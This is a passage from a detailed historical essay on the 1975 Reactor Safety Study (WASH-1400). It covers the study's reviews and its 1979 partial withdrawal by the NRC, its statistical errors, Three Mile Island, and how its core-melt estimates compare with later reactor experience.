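The national figures depended on treating two plants, Surry and Peach Bottom, as typical of 100. The Reactor Safety Study acknowledged that this was questionable but argued that it probably overstated the risk. Surry and Peach Bottom were the 24th and 34th large reactors to start operating, and the AEC had tightened its safety rules since engineers began designing them in 1966. The study predicted that later plants would be safer, provided that the country kept a competent regulator and kept funding safety research. It advised against using the results for more than 100 reactors or more than about five years.

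The AEC staff wrote that the draft lacked the information needed to judge whether the two chosen plants were typical. Newer rules may well have made later plants safer on average, but that does not show that these two were typical. The staff listed several unusual features, including a pipe arrangement at Surry that affected one of its most important accident paths. Such differences could make another plant safer or more dangerous. A plant might also have a weakness that neither Surry nor Peach Bottom had, and studying those two reactors more carefully would never reveal it.

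### The Executive Summary and the press release

The final report had a main volume, eleven technical appendices, and a 12-page Executive Summary that grew out of the section Ramey had added. The report stated that it made no judgement about whether the risk was acceptable, but its comparisons made the risk look very small.

The Reactor Safety Study reported that other accidents and natural disasters were about 10,000 times more likely than 100 nuclear plants to kill large numbers of people. Plane crashes killed at least 100 people about once every two years, while the reactors would do so once in 100,000 years. The study estimated that a reactor accident that killed 1,000 people was about as likely as a meteorite that did the same. It put a person's yearly chance of death at 1 in 4,000 for motor vehicles, 1 in 2 million for lightning and 1 in 5 billion for reactor accidents.

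The figure of 1 in 5 billion was an average for people living near a reactor, and the AEC's regulatory staff had pointed out that individual risks vary a great deal with distance from a plant. The figure is also hard to reconcile with another table in the summary, which listed two expected deaths a year from reactors among the 15 million people living within 25 miles of a reactor site. That is a yearly risk of 1 in 7.5 million per person, more than 600 times the other figure. The most likely explanation is that the two deaths include later cancers and the 1 in 5 billion does not.

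The Rasmussen study's graphs comparing reactors with fires and plane crashes counted only early deaths, as a footnote explained. Leaving out cancers made a large difference. For an accident with a chance of one in a million per reactor-year, the study predicted 170 extra cancers a year, or about 5,000 if that rate lasted 30 years. Its figures imply fewer than ten early deaths at the same level of probability.

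The Rasmussen study had no figures for the long-term deaths caused by fires, explosions or chemical leaks, so it could not compare them with long-term deaths from reactor accidents. Instead, it compared radiation-induced cancers with the normal number of cancers. An extra 170 cases would be hard to notice among the 17,000 that the exposed population would have each year anyway. But an effect that is hard to detect in health statistics can still involve thousands of people.

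The NRC's press release of October 1975 made a slightly broader claim than the summary. Hendrie quotes it as saying that nuclear plants were about 10,000 times less likely to cause "fatal accidents" than other human activities, whereas the summary had made that comparison only for accidents with large numbers of deaths. The release repeated the chance of 1 in 5 billion for a person living near a plant, and quoted the NRC's chairman at the time, who called the report "soundly based and impressive". The passages Hendrie reproduces do not mention the factor of 5.

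### The comments on the draft

The AEC had sent out a draft for comment on 20 August 1974. About 90 organizations and individuals replied with some 1,800 pages of comments, according to the NRC's *Analysis of Comments on the Draft WASH-1400 Report* (1975), an appendix to the final report. Rasmussen's team had invited comments from critics of nuclear power as well as from reactor makers, utilities and other parts of the government.

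The reviewers had little time for such a large document. The regulatory staff delivered their comments in early December, and the EPA did not finish its detailed review until August 1975, about two months before the final report came out. Lewis and colleagues write that many reviewers finished after the report was published, and that all of them, as far as the panel knew, had trouble finding information in the report or following its reasoning.

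The AEC's own regulatory staff called the study a "significant breakthrough" and agreed that the risk was very low. They thought the core-melt figure was well above the true rate, in part because the team treated a partly working safety system as a complete failure. They also found mistakes that made the risk look too low. For each accident path, the team had used the median, or middle value, of the possible probabilities. The expected number of accidents depends on the mean, which is higher because a few very high values pull it up. The staff thought that using the median made the risk estimates too low by about a factor of two.

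The staff's most serious objection concerned whether the analysis included every accident path that matters. The team had left earthquakes out of the total because they seemed to add very little. The draft put the chance of an earthquake stronger than a plant's design allowed for at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million per year. It put the chance that an earthquake at the design limit would lead to a core melt at between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100. Multiplying the highest values gives 1 in 100,000 per year, about a sixth of the draft's total for core melts from all causes. A stronger earthquake would presumably do more damage, so the true contribution could be larger. The staff judged the analysis "too shallow to justify the conclusions reached".

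These reviewers worked for the agency that had sponsored the study, which may have given them a reason to go easy on it. They endorsed its main conclusion, but they also made specific criticisms, some that it overstated the risk and others that it understated it. This makes their review more credible than a simple endorsement would have been.

The EPA thought the method was useful and found that most of the errors made little difference. But it thought that correcting one of them, on boiling water reactors that failed to shut down after a transient, could as much as double the estimate of overall risk. Rasmussen's team agreed that they had been too optimistic about whether operators would start a backup shutdown system in time. They raised the estimated chance of operator failure from 3 in 100 to 1 in 10, which tripled the probability of those accidents. The EPA worried most that the comparisons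 with other hazards implied that the risk was acceptable. The team replied that they had made no such judgement. They kept the comparisons but added the uncertainties to the graphs.

Outside the government, the American Physical Society's study group, which Harold Lewis also chaired, concentrated on long-term harm. It argued that the draft badly understated the radiation people would receive over the years from contaminated ground, and therefore the number of cancers. The Union of Concerned Scientists and the Sierra Club, an environmental group, commented jointly. They doubted that fault trees could give trustworthy absolute probabilities, and they also thought the draft understated the harm. The Electric Power Research Institute, which does research for the utilities, reviewed the study too.

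The final version contained an almost entirely new appendix on consequences. The estimated average number of cancer deaths rose about sevenfold, mainly because the draft had overestimated how quickly radioactive caesium would weather away. The estimated area from which people would have to move rose tenfold. The estimated probability of a core melt fell only slightly, from 6 to 5 in 100,000 per reactor-year, as the team corrected small errors in both directions.

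The draft gave its consequence estimates an uncertainty of a factor of three either way. Within about a year, the correction of one mistake moved the cancer estimate well outside that range. An error band calculated from uncertain inputs does not allow for analysts' mistakes.

In March 1975, while the team was revising the draft, a fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama burned through electrical cables and disabled several safety systems at once. The draft had included no probability for a fire like this. The team added one and concluded that it made no significant difference to the total. They judged that most of the other comments on the draft needed no reply, and the Lewis Committee later criticized how they had handled the valid ones.

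### What the trees revealed

Despite these faults, Rasmussen's team made new findings about reactors. Experts had spent years arguing about the sudden break of a very large pipe or the rupture of the reactor vessel, but neither contributed much to the study's total. Smaller leaks, transients and human errors mattered more, partly because they happen much more often. A minor fault can matter more than a rare, violent accident if it occurs every year and occasionally coincides with a second failure.

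Wellock writes that experts had long spoken of a core melt as a one-in-a-million event, and that the draft's headline figure of 1 in 17,000 shocked even Rasmussen. That figure was almost 60 times higher. The AEC had commissioned the study partly to reassure the public, and the study's staff director and several of his colleagues were AEC employees. But if they had set out to produce a comforting probability, they would hardly have chosen one this high. The sponsor's interest is much easier to see in the Executive Summary, where the choice of comparisons could make the same results look reassuring.

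The results were also useful in practice. At Surry, the largest contributor to the chance of a core melt was a problem with check valves (valves that let water flow in only one direction). Lewis and colleagues report that this problem had been dealt with at the affected reactors by 1978. Engineers could make that repair without knowing whether the true chance of a core melt was 1 in 4,000 or 1 in 100,000.

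## The Lewis Committee's review and the withdrawal of 1979

Morris Udall, an Arizona Democrat, chaired the House committee that oversaw nuclear policy, and he knew that many scientists were unhappy with the Rasmussen study. He also objected to how people were using it. In a January 1979 television discussion, The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, he recalled that supporters of the Price-Anderson Act had treated the study as strong assurance that reactors were safe.

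Udall held hearings in June 1976, and his staff published a report on the study in January 1977. That March he asked the NRC to convene a group that included outside critics of the study to write a new Executive Summary. Lewis and colleagues reprint the letters that followed. The NRC's chairman, Marcus Rowden, declined, arguing that the summary expressed the views of the people who did the study and that a second summary by others would not change that. He offered instead an independent review of the comments on the final report and of recent progress in risk assessment. Udall dropped his request for a new summary but insisted that the reviewers judge the accuracy and limits of the study itself.

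### Choosing the reviewers

Saul Levine, who had run the Rasmussen study from day to day and now headed the NRC's research office, recruited Harold Lewis as chairman. The two redrafted the group's charter and drew up a list of members that included people who had criticized the study, people who had praised it and people who had taken no position. The commissioners approved the list on 30 June 1977.

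| Member | Post in 1977 | Earlier connection with the subject |
|---|---|---|
| Harold Lewis (chairman) | University of California, Santa Barbara | Chaired the American Physical Society's 1975 study of reactor safety |
| Robert Budnitz | Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory | Member of the Physical Society's study group |
| Herbert Kouts | Brookhaven National Laboratory | Former head of reactor safety research at the AEC and then of research at the NRC |
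| Walter Loewenstein | Electric Power Research Institute | Employer had reviewed the Rasmussen study |
| William Rowe | Environmental Protection Agency | Employer had reviewed the Rasmussen study |
| Frank von Hippel | Princeton University | Member of the Physical Society's study group and a well-known critic of the Rasmussen study |
| Fredrik Zachariasen | California Institute of Technology | None listed |

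Letting the study's manager help pick its reviewers was a poor arrangement, even with critics on the list. It looked worse in the spring of 1978, when Budnitz accepted a job as Levine's deputy. He started in August, a month before the committee reported. In a letter that Lewis and colleagues also reprint, Lewis told the NRC that he would keep Budnitz on the committee. He called Budnitz an honorable man and pointed out that other members also had prior involvement, including Kouts, who had spent years at the AEC, and von Hippel, who had published criticism. He rejected the idea that "only those who have no prior experience in a subject are credible".

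Lewis was right that a rule against prior involvement would have excluded most of his committee. But his argument is less convincing for a reviewer with a new job than for one with an old opinion, because a future employer can still reward or punish the reviewer. The best evidence that the committee stayed independent is its report, which embarrassed both Levine and the agency that had paid for the review. Lewis wrote in his covering letter that the commissioners had never tried to influence it.

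### Too high or too low

The committee met 12 times and reported in September 1978. Lewis and colleagues could not tell whether the study's probability of a core melt was too high or too low. They were certain that its error bands were too narrow, but could not say by how much.

The Rasmussen study's factor of 5 in either direction gave a range of 1 in 4,000 to 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year. If the proper factor had been 20, for example, the range would have been 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 400,000. The committee did not offer a factor of its own.

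The Lewis Committee could not correct the central estimate because it found errors in both directions and saw no way to tell which were larger. Rasmussen's team had given too little credit to operators who improvise during an accident, and had often followed the regulators' habit of choosing a pessimistic value when the true value was uncertain. Both raised the estimate. The team had also handled common-cause failures badly and might have missed whole classes of accident, which would have lowered it.

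On The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, an interviewer asked Lewis whether nuclear power was less safe than people had thought. He said no, but that "we're not as clear about the safety of nuclear power as we were". Henry Kendall, a physicist and co-founder of the Union of Concerned Scientists, said on the same programme that the review had demolished the industry's position that reactors were proven safe, but he agreed that it did not prove them unsafe.

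The committee did suggest a wider range for one part of the study, the number of cancers after an accident. Rasmussen's team had said the true number of cancer deaths might be anywhere from one-sixth to three times their estimate. After consulting specialists, Lewis and colleagues thought the upper limit should be about five times the estimate, and certainly no more than ten.

Part of the difference came from the choice of model. The team used only a model in which a dose of radiation adds a fixed number of cancers, whatever the normal rate. In another model, the dose multiplies the normal rate, so it causes more cancers as people age and that rate rises. If every type of cancer followed this second model, the estimate would rise by a factor of 1.5 to 4, depending on how long the effect lasted. Nobody yet knew which model was right, and a fair error band would have allowed for both.

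### Three control rods

The committee most harshly criticised a calculation about control rods, which stop the chain reaction by absorbing neutrons when they enter the core. Rasmussen's team wanted the probability that three neighbouring rods in a boiling water reactor would all fail to enter. In practice, a single rod failed about 1 time in 10,000.

The team did not know how often rods failed together, so they made two simple models. The lower model treated the three failures as independent. The upper model assumed that in 1 per cent of the cases in which one rod failed, all three did. The team then took the geometric mean of the two results, which means multiplying them and taking the square root:

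Lower model: (1/10,000)³ = 10⁻¹²

Upper model: 1/100 × 1/10,000 = 10⁻⁶

Geometric mean: √(10⁻¹² × 10⁻⁶) = 10⁻⁹

An ordinary average gives a very different answer:

(10⁻¹² + 10⁻⁶)/2 ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁷

This is about 500 times the published figure of one in a billion, although both figures come from the same two models and the same data.

The team justified the square root by assuming that the true value followed a log-normal distribution, a bell curve on a scale of powers of ten, and that their two models were equally far from its middle. Lewis and colleagues saw no reason to believe either assumption. They thought the lower model was absurd and wrote that the arbitrariness of the procedure "boggles the mind".

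Even if both assumptions were true, the square root would give the median of the distribution, and the mean would be far higher. If there is a 5 per cent chance that the true value lies below the lower model's estimate and a 5 per cent chance that it lies above the upper model's, the mean is about 7 × 10⁻⁶. That is nearly 7,000 times the published figure and higher than the upper model's estimate.

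The method also lowers the estimated risk when an analyst adds equipment that does no good. With four rods instead of three, the lower model's estimate would fall to 10⁻¹⁶, while the upper model's would stay at 10⁻⁶ because a shared cause would still disable every rod. The geometric mean would therefore fall a hundredfold, to 10⁻¹¹. But if 1 per cent of failures really were shared, the chance of losing all the rods would be about one in a million with three rods or four.

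The NRC staff later used the fault found in Germany to estimate the probability that the entire shutdown system would fail. Their figure was only four to five times higher than the Rasmussen study's, so the error did not make the whole study 500 times too optimistic. Lewis and colleagues explained that the control-rod calculation had caused so much anger because its mathematics was clear enough to settle the argument. In disputes that depended on judgement, each side could only assert that the other was wrong.

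For cases like this, the committee advised analysts to publish realistic upper and lower bounds and carry the uncertainty through the rest of the calculation. The square root had hidden a millionfold disagreement between the two models behind a single number. NRC staff had continued to defend it, and the committee said that some of them had developed a "siege mentality" and no longer distinguished reasonable attacks from unreasonable ones.

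### The Browns Ferry fire

The fire at Browns Ferry on 22 March 1975 was the most serious accident up to then at a commercial reactor of this general type in the United States. The cables of different safety systems were not kept apart as the rules required, so a fire in one place could damage several systems.

The reactor shut down, but its fuel still gave off heat and boiled away the cooling water. The operators needed relief valves to keep the pressure low while they replaced the water. Seven of the eleven valves failed early in the fire, and the other four failed after five and a half hours. That left one pump, designed for another job and too small to keep up for long, but workers repaired the valves in time.

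Rasmussen's team added an analysis of the fire to their final report and estimated that it had had a 1 in 300 chance of causing a core melt. To reach this figure, they needed to know how likely it was that the last four valves would have failed sooner, when the fuel was hotter and the water was boiling away faster. They assumed that the valves were equally likely to fail at any moment, with an average life of five and a half hours. The chance of failure by time *t* is then

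1 − e^(−*t*/5.5),

which comes to 63 per cent at five and a half hours. The team therefore put the chance of an earlier failure at 63 per cent.

The real cause was a lack of compressed air, which had little to do with chance. The valves ran on air from a shared tank, and the operators had used them so often that it ran out. Lewis and colleagues compared the calculation to applying the same formula to a car that has gone 250 miles on a full tank of petrol. The formula gives the car about a 15 per cent chance of going 500 miles on the next tank.

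The figure of 63 per cent also gave no information about these particular valves. Taking a single observed failure time as the average life, and then calculating the probability of an earlier failure, gives 63 per cent whether the valves lasted ten minutes or ten years.

This mistake probably made the fire look more dangerous than it was. The team used a similar method for repair times, where it could understate the danger because it allows some chance of an almost instant repair. The committee declined to say whether 1 in 300 was too high or too low. It also declined to call the fire a near miss, since that would require knowing which events could easily have gone differently.

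Lewis and colleagues said the study could not have predicted the fire, because nobody reading it would have picked out fire as an important cause of accidents, though they did not find the question entirely useful. They also credited the plant's staff with saving the reactor. Human error had started the fire, and the staff then improvised in ways that no event tree had included.

### Missing accidents

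No analyst can list every possible accident, so the committee asked whether Rasmussen's team had missed any significant ones, meaning any that would at least double the overall risk. Since 1975 nobody had found a new accident path that large, except possibly Browns Ferry. Some members concluded that undiscovered accidents might multiply the risk by a small factor at most. Others had "a nagging uncertainty that something will turn up".

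Three years without a discovery is fairly weak evidence, since the most important missing accidents might also be the hardest to imagine. The committee was more worried about common-cause failures. Rasmussen's team had looked for them mainly in accident paths it had already selected for other reasons. A fire or an earthquake could make a discarded path important by causing several unlikely failures at once.

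In its earthquake analysis, for example, the team reasoned that at least two safety systems would have to fail before an earthquake could melt the core. It used the square-root method to estimate the chance that both would fail, but forgot to allow for the number of possible pairs. A plant with ten such systems has 45 pairs, so the omission could matter a great deal. Lewis and colleagues cited another calculation, by T. Hsieh and David Okrent, that accounted for mistakes in design and construction and found that earthquakes might add significantly to the risk. Lewis's group did not say which result was right, because nobody had done a good enough analysis.

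The committee also criticized the study for extending its results from two reactors to 100. The boiling water reactor in the study had an automatic pump shutdown that cut the calculated chance of one type of core melt by a factor of 10. Many other reactors lacked this feature in 1975, and some still did in 1978. Rasmussen's team had warned that the two plants might not be typical but did not widen the error bands to allow for this.

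### A report that few people could check

The Rasmussen study was nearly a foot thick, with no index and no continuous page numbers. Lewis and colleagues described how a reader would follow a calculation from the main report to one appendix and then another without finding its source. They compared this to looking for the verb in a German sentence. About 30 pages on common-cause failures appeared word for word in two places, and a third part of the report referred readers to both with no note that they were identical.

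These faults made the study less scrutable, meaning outside experts could not easily follow or repeat its calculations. The committee noted that an obscure calculation may still be correct. But specialists can trust a long report only if they can pick a subject they know, follow the report's treatment of it and find it sound.

The committee did this with a claim about polluted water. Rasmussen's team had written that radioactive strontium from a melted core would stay well below the legal limit even in a fairly small river, one carrying 13,000 cubic feet of water per second (about 32 billion litres a day). Another part of the study gave a release of more than 100 curies of strontium a day (the curie is a unit of radioactivity). Dividing that release by the river's daily flow gives about 3 billionths of a curie per litre, which was ten times the limit for drinking water.

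Most people would never attempt such a check because they read only the Executive Summary. Lewis and colleagues called the summary "a poor description of the contents of the report". It was written for the public in a soothing tone, whereas an executive summary normally gives a busy decision-maker the main results. It did not show the full consequences of an accident or sufficiently emphasize how uncertain the probabilities were. The committee thought the NRC should have published the comparisons with other dangers separately, if at all.

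### The reviewers and the staff

Lewis and his colleagues regarded peer review as the best way to check a study this complicated, and they found that it had largely failed. There was too little time, and a very large share of the qualified reviewers worked in the reactor industry. The staff also ignored or evaded some good criticism. For example, several reviewers asked them to label the deaths in the summary's main graphs "early fatalities", but the staff left out the word "early".

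To answer doubts about fault trees, the staff published a chart of 50 cases in which the predicted failure rate was within a factor of 4 of the real one. Lewis and colleagues pointed out that the successful predictions were for simple devices, such as meters and switches, whose failure rates depended on a single part with a known rate. The chart was therefore weak evidence that fault trees worked for a whole reactor.

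One reviewer told the committee that his company had found 45 deficiencies in the draft and that 34 of them remained in the final report. The details he gave do not seem to support that total. He said that the staff had discussed 23 of the deficiencies, 14 of them adequately, and had made eight other revisions, of which four were adequate, three were improvements and one was inadequate. If the 14 adequate discussions resolved the deficiencies they addressed, 24 remained, or 27 if the three improvements did not go far enough. Even 24 is more than half of the original 45. The reviewer may have made a mistake or counted differently. Lewis and colleagues quoted him without checking the sum and said that they were not endorsing individual comments.

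The critics deserved some of the blame too. The committee complained that in reactor safety a peer comment had come to mean "anything written by anybody to anybody asserting anything about anything". Arguments about whether society should accept nuclear power had taken up time that the few competent reviewers could have spent on the calculations. The Reactor Safety Study had invited those arguments by making the risk look acceptable in its summary.

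Mistakes also got more or less attention depending on whether they raised or lowered the estimated risk. Rasmussen's team smoothed their results by adding to each category of radioactive release 10 per cent of the probability of the categories next to it. The committee called this "plain wrong", although its effect was not large. The smoothing had raised the estimated risk, and the committee remarked that there would have been an outcry if it had lowered the estimate.

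### An accusation of dishonesty

The Union of Concerned Scientists made a more serious charge. Its executive director, Daniel Ford, told the committee that Rasmussen's team had deliberately avoided evidence about quality assurance that might cast doubt on reactor safety. Quality assurance checks are meant to ensure that builders follow the design and use sound parts.

Ford relied on two memos by E. Gilbert, a member of the team. Gilbert had described two ways to cover quality assurance. The team could look only for evidence that manufacturers, plant owners and the AEC were checking quality properly, or it could examine the faults that inspectors had found. He recommended the second. In the end, the study left out a whole section on quality assurance that the team had written.

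Lewis and colleagues concluded that the charge of dishonesty was "without merit", because Gilbert had recommended the honest approach. They still found it hard to understand how the team could have seriously considered the alternative, and said that considering it deserved strong disapproval. Von Hippel dissociated himself from this part of the report.

The committee's conclusion seems too generous. Gilbert recommended looking at the real faults "to reach a finding" that the AEC had caught all the major ones and that they had been corrected, so he had a conclusion in mind before he began. The team and Gilbert also explained the missing section differently. The team said it was not relevant to the task for which they had written it. Gilbert told the committee that the section showed the inspectors' competence, but that opponents of nuclear power could have used the same facts in damaging ways.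 He thought Rasmussen and Levine were right to leave it out.

This suggests that worry about public reaction may have affected what the study included, though it does not prove that anyone lied or changed a probability. Levine had helped decide what to include and later helped choose the committee that reviewed the study, which is a good reason to keep a study's managers from choosing its reviewers.

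### A sound method and one doubter

Despite all this, the committee wanted the NRC to use the Rasmussen study's method more. Lewis and colleagues called event trees and fault trees sound, and they described the study as a large advance on earlier work. They thought it was still the most complete account of reactor accident probabilities. They accepted the use of expert judgement where data were missing, as long as the analysts labelled it as such and the experts had relevant experience.

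The Lewis Committee particularly valued the study's findings on which accidents mattered most, and complained that the NRC had not changed its research and regulation enough to reflect them. The committee wanted the agency to use the study's method to decide where to focus its effort.

Von Hippel doubted that the method could show the risk to be well below the limit set by experience. In a second footnote, he noted that the total had to include many accident paths, both known and unknown. An analyst can study each known path carefully and still have no reliable figure for the unknown ones. The other members did not sign these footnotes, but they found that the error bands were too narrow by an unknown amount. That finding gives von Hippel's doubt some support, because it meant nobody could be sure that the true risk was far below 1 in 100 per reactor-year.

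### The statement of January 1979

The NRC accepted the committee's findings in a policy statement on 18 January 1979. Hendrie sent it to Udall and two other congressional committee chairmen. The agency withdrew "any explicit or implicit past endorsement" of the Executive Summary and agreed that the peer review had been inadequate. It also said it no longer regarded the study's estimate of the overall risk of a reactor accident as reliable.

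The commissioners did not withdraw the whole study. Staff could still use the parts whose data and methods were good enough, and the commissioners supported wider use of probabilistic risk assessment in regulation. They ordered the staff to send the committee's report and the new statement to everyone known to have received the study. Anyone who later asked for the study or its summary would also get the committee's report.

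The instructions to staff distinguished between absolute and relative probabilities. An absolute probability is how often an accident will happen, such as once in 20,000 reactor-years. A relative probability is how much more likely one accident is than another. Staff could use the method to rank accidents or compare designs, provided that the cases were similar enough that gaps in the data would not distort the comparison. They could estimate an absolute probability for part of a plant only if they had adequate data and could either state the uncertainty or show that the estimate was conservative. They could not use the study's own probabilities as the main basis for any regulatory decision.

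This distinction makes sense because an error that affects two estimates equally doesn't change their ratio. If an analyst puts two accidents at 1 in 50,000 and 1 in 500,000 per reactor-year, and both figures are ten times too low, the analyst is badly wrong about how often to expect either accident but right that the first is ten times as likely. However, an error that affects only one estimate can change the ranking. The square-root method, for instance, made certain combined failures look very rare but didn't change the estimates for ordinary single failures, so it could have moved a serious accident well down the list.

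Staff who compared reactors with other dangers now had to mention the wide uncertainty. Hendrie also passed on an instruction to point out how hard it is to be confident in any estimate far below the limit set by experience. The NRC had thus made a rule of something very close to von Hippel's footnote, which the other six members had not joined.

The NRC had also checked how far its past decisions depended on the study. In December 1978 Harold Denton, the head of its reactor regulation office, reported that staff had mentioned the study often but had seldom relied on it. He found only three uses that needed another look: helping to set requirements for a planned breeder reactor at Clinch River in Tennessee, choosing a safety target for shutdown failures, and supporting the staff's view that backup for the direct-current power supply was adequate. An NRC lawyer who shared the committee chairman's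 surname sent Denton's survey to the appeal board in a licensing case (Lewis 1979).

Denton's office was largely judging its own decisions, so its conclusion that little had gone wrong deserves some caution. But the office also admitted in the survey that most of the agency's letters about the study had not properly stated its uncertainties. D. L. Basdekas had argued in a memo to the commission's secretary that reliance on the study had contributed to bad decisions and misleading statements to Congress. Denton acknowledged that the study might have helped calm concerns that deserved a closer look.

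The commissioners had told their staff to use risk assessment more, with better data and proper review, but many of the staff seem to have heard only the criticism. Tom Murley, who later ran the reactor regulation office, recalled in an NRC history that the decision "had a chilling effect on the staff". This effect lasted about two months, until the accident at Three Mile Island.

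## How the reactor estimates compare with later experience

The Lewis Committee could not tell whether the Rasmussen study's figure of one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years was too high or too low. The Electric Power Research Institute, which American utilities fund, published a comparison of the committee's review with two of the institute's own. The consulting firm that did the work, Science Applications, Inc., concluded that the study's mean was most likely 12 times too high and could not be as much as 4 times too low.

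This answer suited the utilities because they owned the reactors. The consultants were also comparing reviews by their client, EPRI, with someone else's, and found that EPRI had covered essentially the same issues "in greater detail". Walter Loewenstein of EPRI had sat on the committee that reached the less certain answer.

The factor of 12 applies to the mean, which is higher than the median of 1 in 20,000. If the study's range of a factor of 5 in either direction covers the middle 90 per cent of a log-normal distribution, the mean is about 1 in 12,000. Dividing that by 12 gives roughly 1 in 150,000 per reactor-year.

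The same consultants found that the study's error bars were too narrow by a factor of 13. The top of Rasmussen's range for core melts was 25 times the bottom. If the factor of 13 applies to that ratio, the top should have been 325 times the bottom. If it applies separately to each side of the central figure, the top should have been more than 4,000 times the bottom. The Lewis Committee had never quantified this error. The consultants' finding is more believable than the factor of 12, because the utilities gained nothing from it.

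*WASH-1400: A Comparison of Experience and Prediction*, published in *Nuclear Technology* in 1981, used operating records to support EPRI's side. It compared the study's predictions with the records of three groups of reactors: American commercial light water reactors (the family that includes both of Rasmussen's types), all light water reactors worldwide, and that worldwide group plus the US Navy's reactors. It concluded that the study's median could not be too low by more than a factor of 4, so the true rate could be no higher than 1 in 5,000 reactor-years. By the rule of three, ruling out a higher rate with 95 per cent confidence would take 15,000 reactor-years without a core melt, far more than the world had accumulated by 1981, even with the Navy's reactors.

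### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, the pumps supplying water to the steam generators stopped at unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The backup pumps failed to deliver water because of an unauthorized maintenance procedure. Pressure in the reactor rose and a relief valve opened, as it should have, but then stuck open. The control panel indicated that the valve had closed. Cooling water escaped through it while the operators, misled by their instruments, shut off pumps that the reactor needed. Part of the core melted.

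Rasmussen's team had anticipated this kind of accident. Small leaks, transients and human errors had ranked high in their results, and Three Mile Island combined all three. The team had also expected most core melts to do little harm outside the plant. Bartel reports that the molten fuel stayed inside the reactor vessel and that the public received no significant dose. The presidential commission on the accident, chaired by the mathematician John Kemeny, noted that the study had ranked this type of accident as the most probable for a similar reactor. An NRC review committee repeated this point in a report reproduced in *Final Reports of the NUREG-1150 Review Committees* (Taylor, 1990), and said the accident had in effect confirmed the study's prediction.

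But the team's trees for Surry did not include the path the Three Mile Island accident took, in which operators misread a meter and turned off pumps they needed. The two reactors also came from different manufacturers and had different steam generators, so the Surry trees would not have fit Three Mile Island without changes. The AEC staff and the Lewis Committee had both warned about generalizing from two plants.

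The study also overestimated the release of radioactive material. Within a year, several people independently noticed that far less had escaped than the study implied, and they told the NRC. The agency then spent years reassessing how much a damaged reactor would release.

Whether the accident was consistent with the study's probability depends on which probability one tests. American commercial reactors had run for about 400 reactor-years. At 1 in 20,000, the chance of at least one core melt in that time is

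1 − (1 − 1/20,000)⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 2 per cent.

The chance is about 10 per cent at 1 in 4,000, the top of the study's range, and 0.3 per cent at the 1 in 150,000 implied by EPRI's factor of 12. One accident cannot show which estimate is right, since unlikely events happen, but it is stronger evidence against the lowest estimate than against the others.

Los Alamos Scientific Laboratory reached a more favorable result in *Evaluation of the Three Mile Island accident in the context of WASH-1400*, finding the accident consistent with the study. However, it tested the probability of a release as small as the one at Three Mile Island, which can occur without a core melt. The Department of Energy, which had inherited the AEC's job of promoting nuclear power, paid for the laboratory's work.

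### How the NRC had used the study

The Kemeny Commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* found that the regulator, the NRC, was so preoccupied with licensing plants that it had not given safety its main attention. Although regulation had been separated from promotion, one of the agency's own commissioners described it as still "fundamentally geared to trying to nurture a growing industry". Staff could label a safety problem "generic" if it affected several plants, and the agency could then license a plant without solving it.

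Robert Bernero, an NRC official, made a more specific criticism in 1983, quoted in Lochbaum's *Failing the Grade* (2000). He said that the nuclear community "got hung up" on using risk analysis to judge whether reactors met a safety goal. It had neglected using the analysis to find and manage weaknesses, which might have helped, since analysts had anticipated an accident like Three Mile Island. The Lewis Committee had made nearly the same complaint six months before the accident. People had been arguing about whether 1 in 20,000 was reassuring when they could have been training operators to deal with small leaks.

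Wellock writes that the accident restored the study's credibility. The NRC started research on earthquakes, fires and human error. German analysts obtained similar results for the Biblis plant. But some findings took years to become regulations. Rasmussen's team identified station blackout, the loss of all alternating-current power, as an important danger in 1975, and the NRC did not issue a rule on it until 1988.

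The industry also took up the method, starting its own programme on severe accidents in 1981. By 1984 it had concluded that such accidents were extremely improbable and would do much less harm than earlier studies had calculated. Bartel says the industry drew these conclusions to try to prevent new regulations. After Three Mile Island, the industry had grounds to expect smaller releases, but it also had an obvious interest in stressing them.

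### Counting the core melts

Reactors have now run long enough to provide a rough test of the study's figure. By the end of 2024, 653 reactors in 35 countries had accumulated 20,163 reactor-years, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) yearbook *Nuclear Power Reactors in the World* (2025). The IAEA database put the total at 20,551 in January 2026. The American share is about 5,000, based on 400 reactor-years before Three Mile Island and some 47 years since with roughly 100 reactors running.

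The United States has had one core melt in a large commercial reactor, at Three Mile Island. That is an average of one per 5,000 reactor-years, but with only one event, chance could have moved the average far from the true rate. Statisticians usually describe rare, independent events with the Poisson distribution. If *m* core melts are expected over the whole record, the chance of seeing exactly *k* is e^(−*m*)*m*^*k*/*k*!.

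To find a 95 per cent interval, one looks for the values of *m* at which the actual count would be surprisingly high or surprisingly low. For a count of one:

Lower limit: 1 − e^(−*m*) = 0.025, so *m* ≈ 0.025

Upper limit: e^(−*m*)(1 + *m*) = 0.025, so *m* ≈ 5.57

Dividing by 5,000 reactor-years gives a range from about 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 900 per reactor-year. That range includes the Rasmussen study's estimate of 1 in 20,000, both ends of the study's own range, and the much lower figure implied by EPRI's factor of 12. Even after nearly 70 years of commercial nuclear power, the American record alone is not enough to choose between these estimates.

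The worldwide record is more informative. An accident destroyed a reactor at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine in 1986, and three reactors melted at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in 2011 after a tsunami knocked out their emergency power. With Three Mile Island, that makes five reactors in three accidents. The table shows how the result depends on which events and reactors are counted. The total of 15,000 reactor-years for light water reactors is approximate.

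| What one counts | Events | Reactor-years | Average rate | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, large commercial reactors | 1 | 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 900 to 1 in 200,000 |
| World, melted reactors | 5 | 20,551 | 1 in 4,100 | 1 in 1,800 to 1 in 12,700 |
| World, accidents | 3 | 20,551 | 1 in 6,900 | 1 in 2,300 to 1 in 33,000 |
| World, light water reactors that melted | 4 | 15,000 | 1 in 3,750 | 1 in 1,500 to 1 in 13,800 |
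| World, accidents at light water reactors | 2 | 15,000 | 1 in 7,500 | 1 in 2,100 to 1 in 62,000 |
| World, melted reactors plus four early partial melts | 9 | 20,551 | 1 in 2,300 | 1 in 1,200 to 1 in 5,000 |

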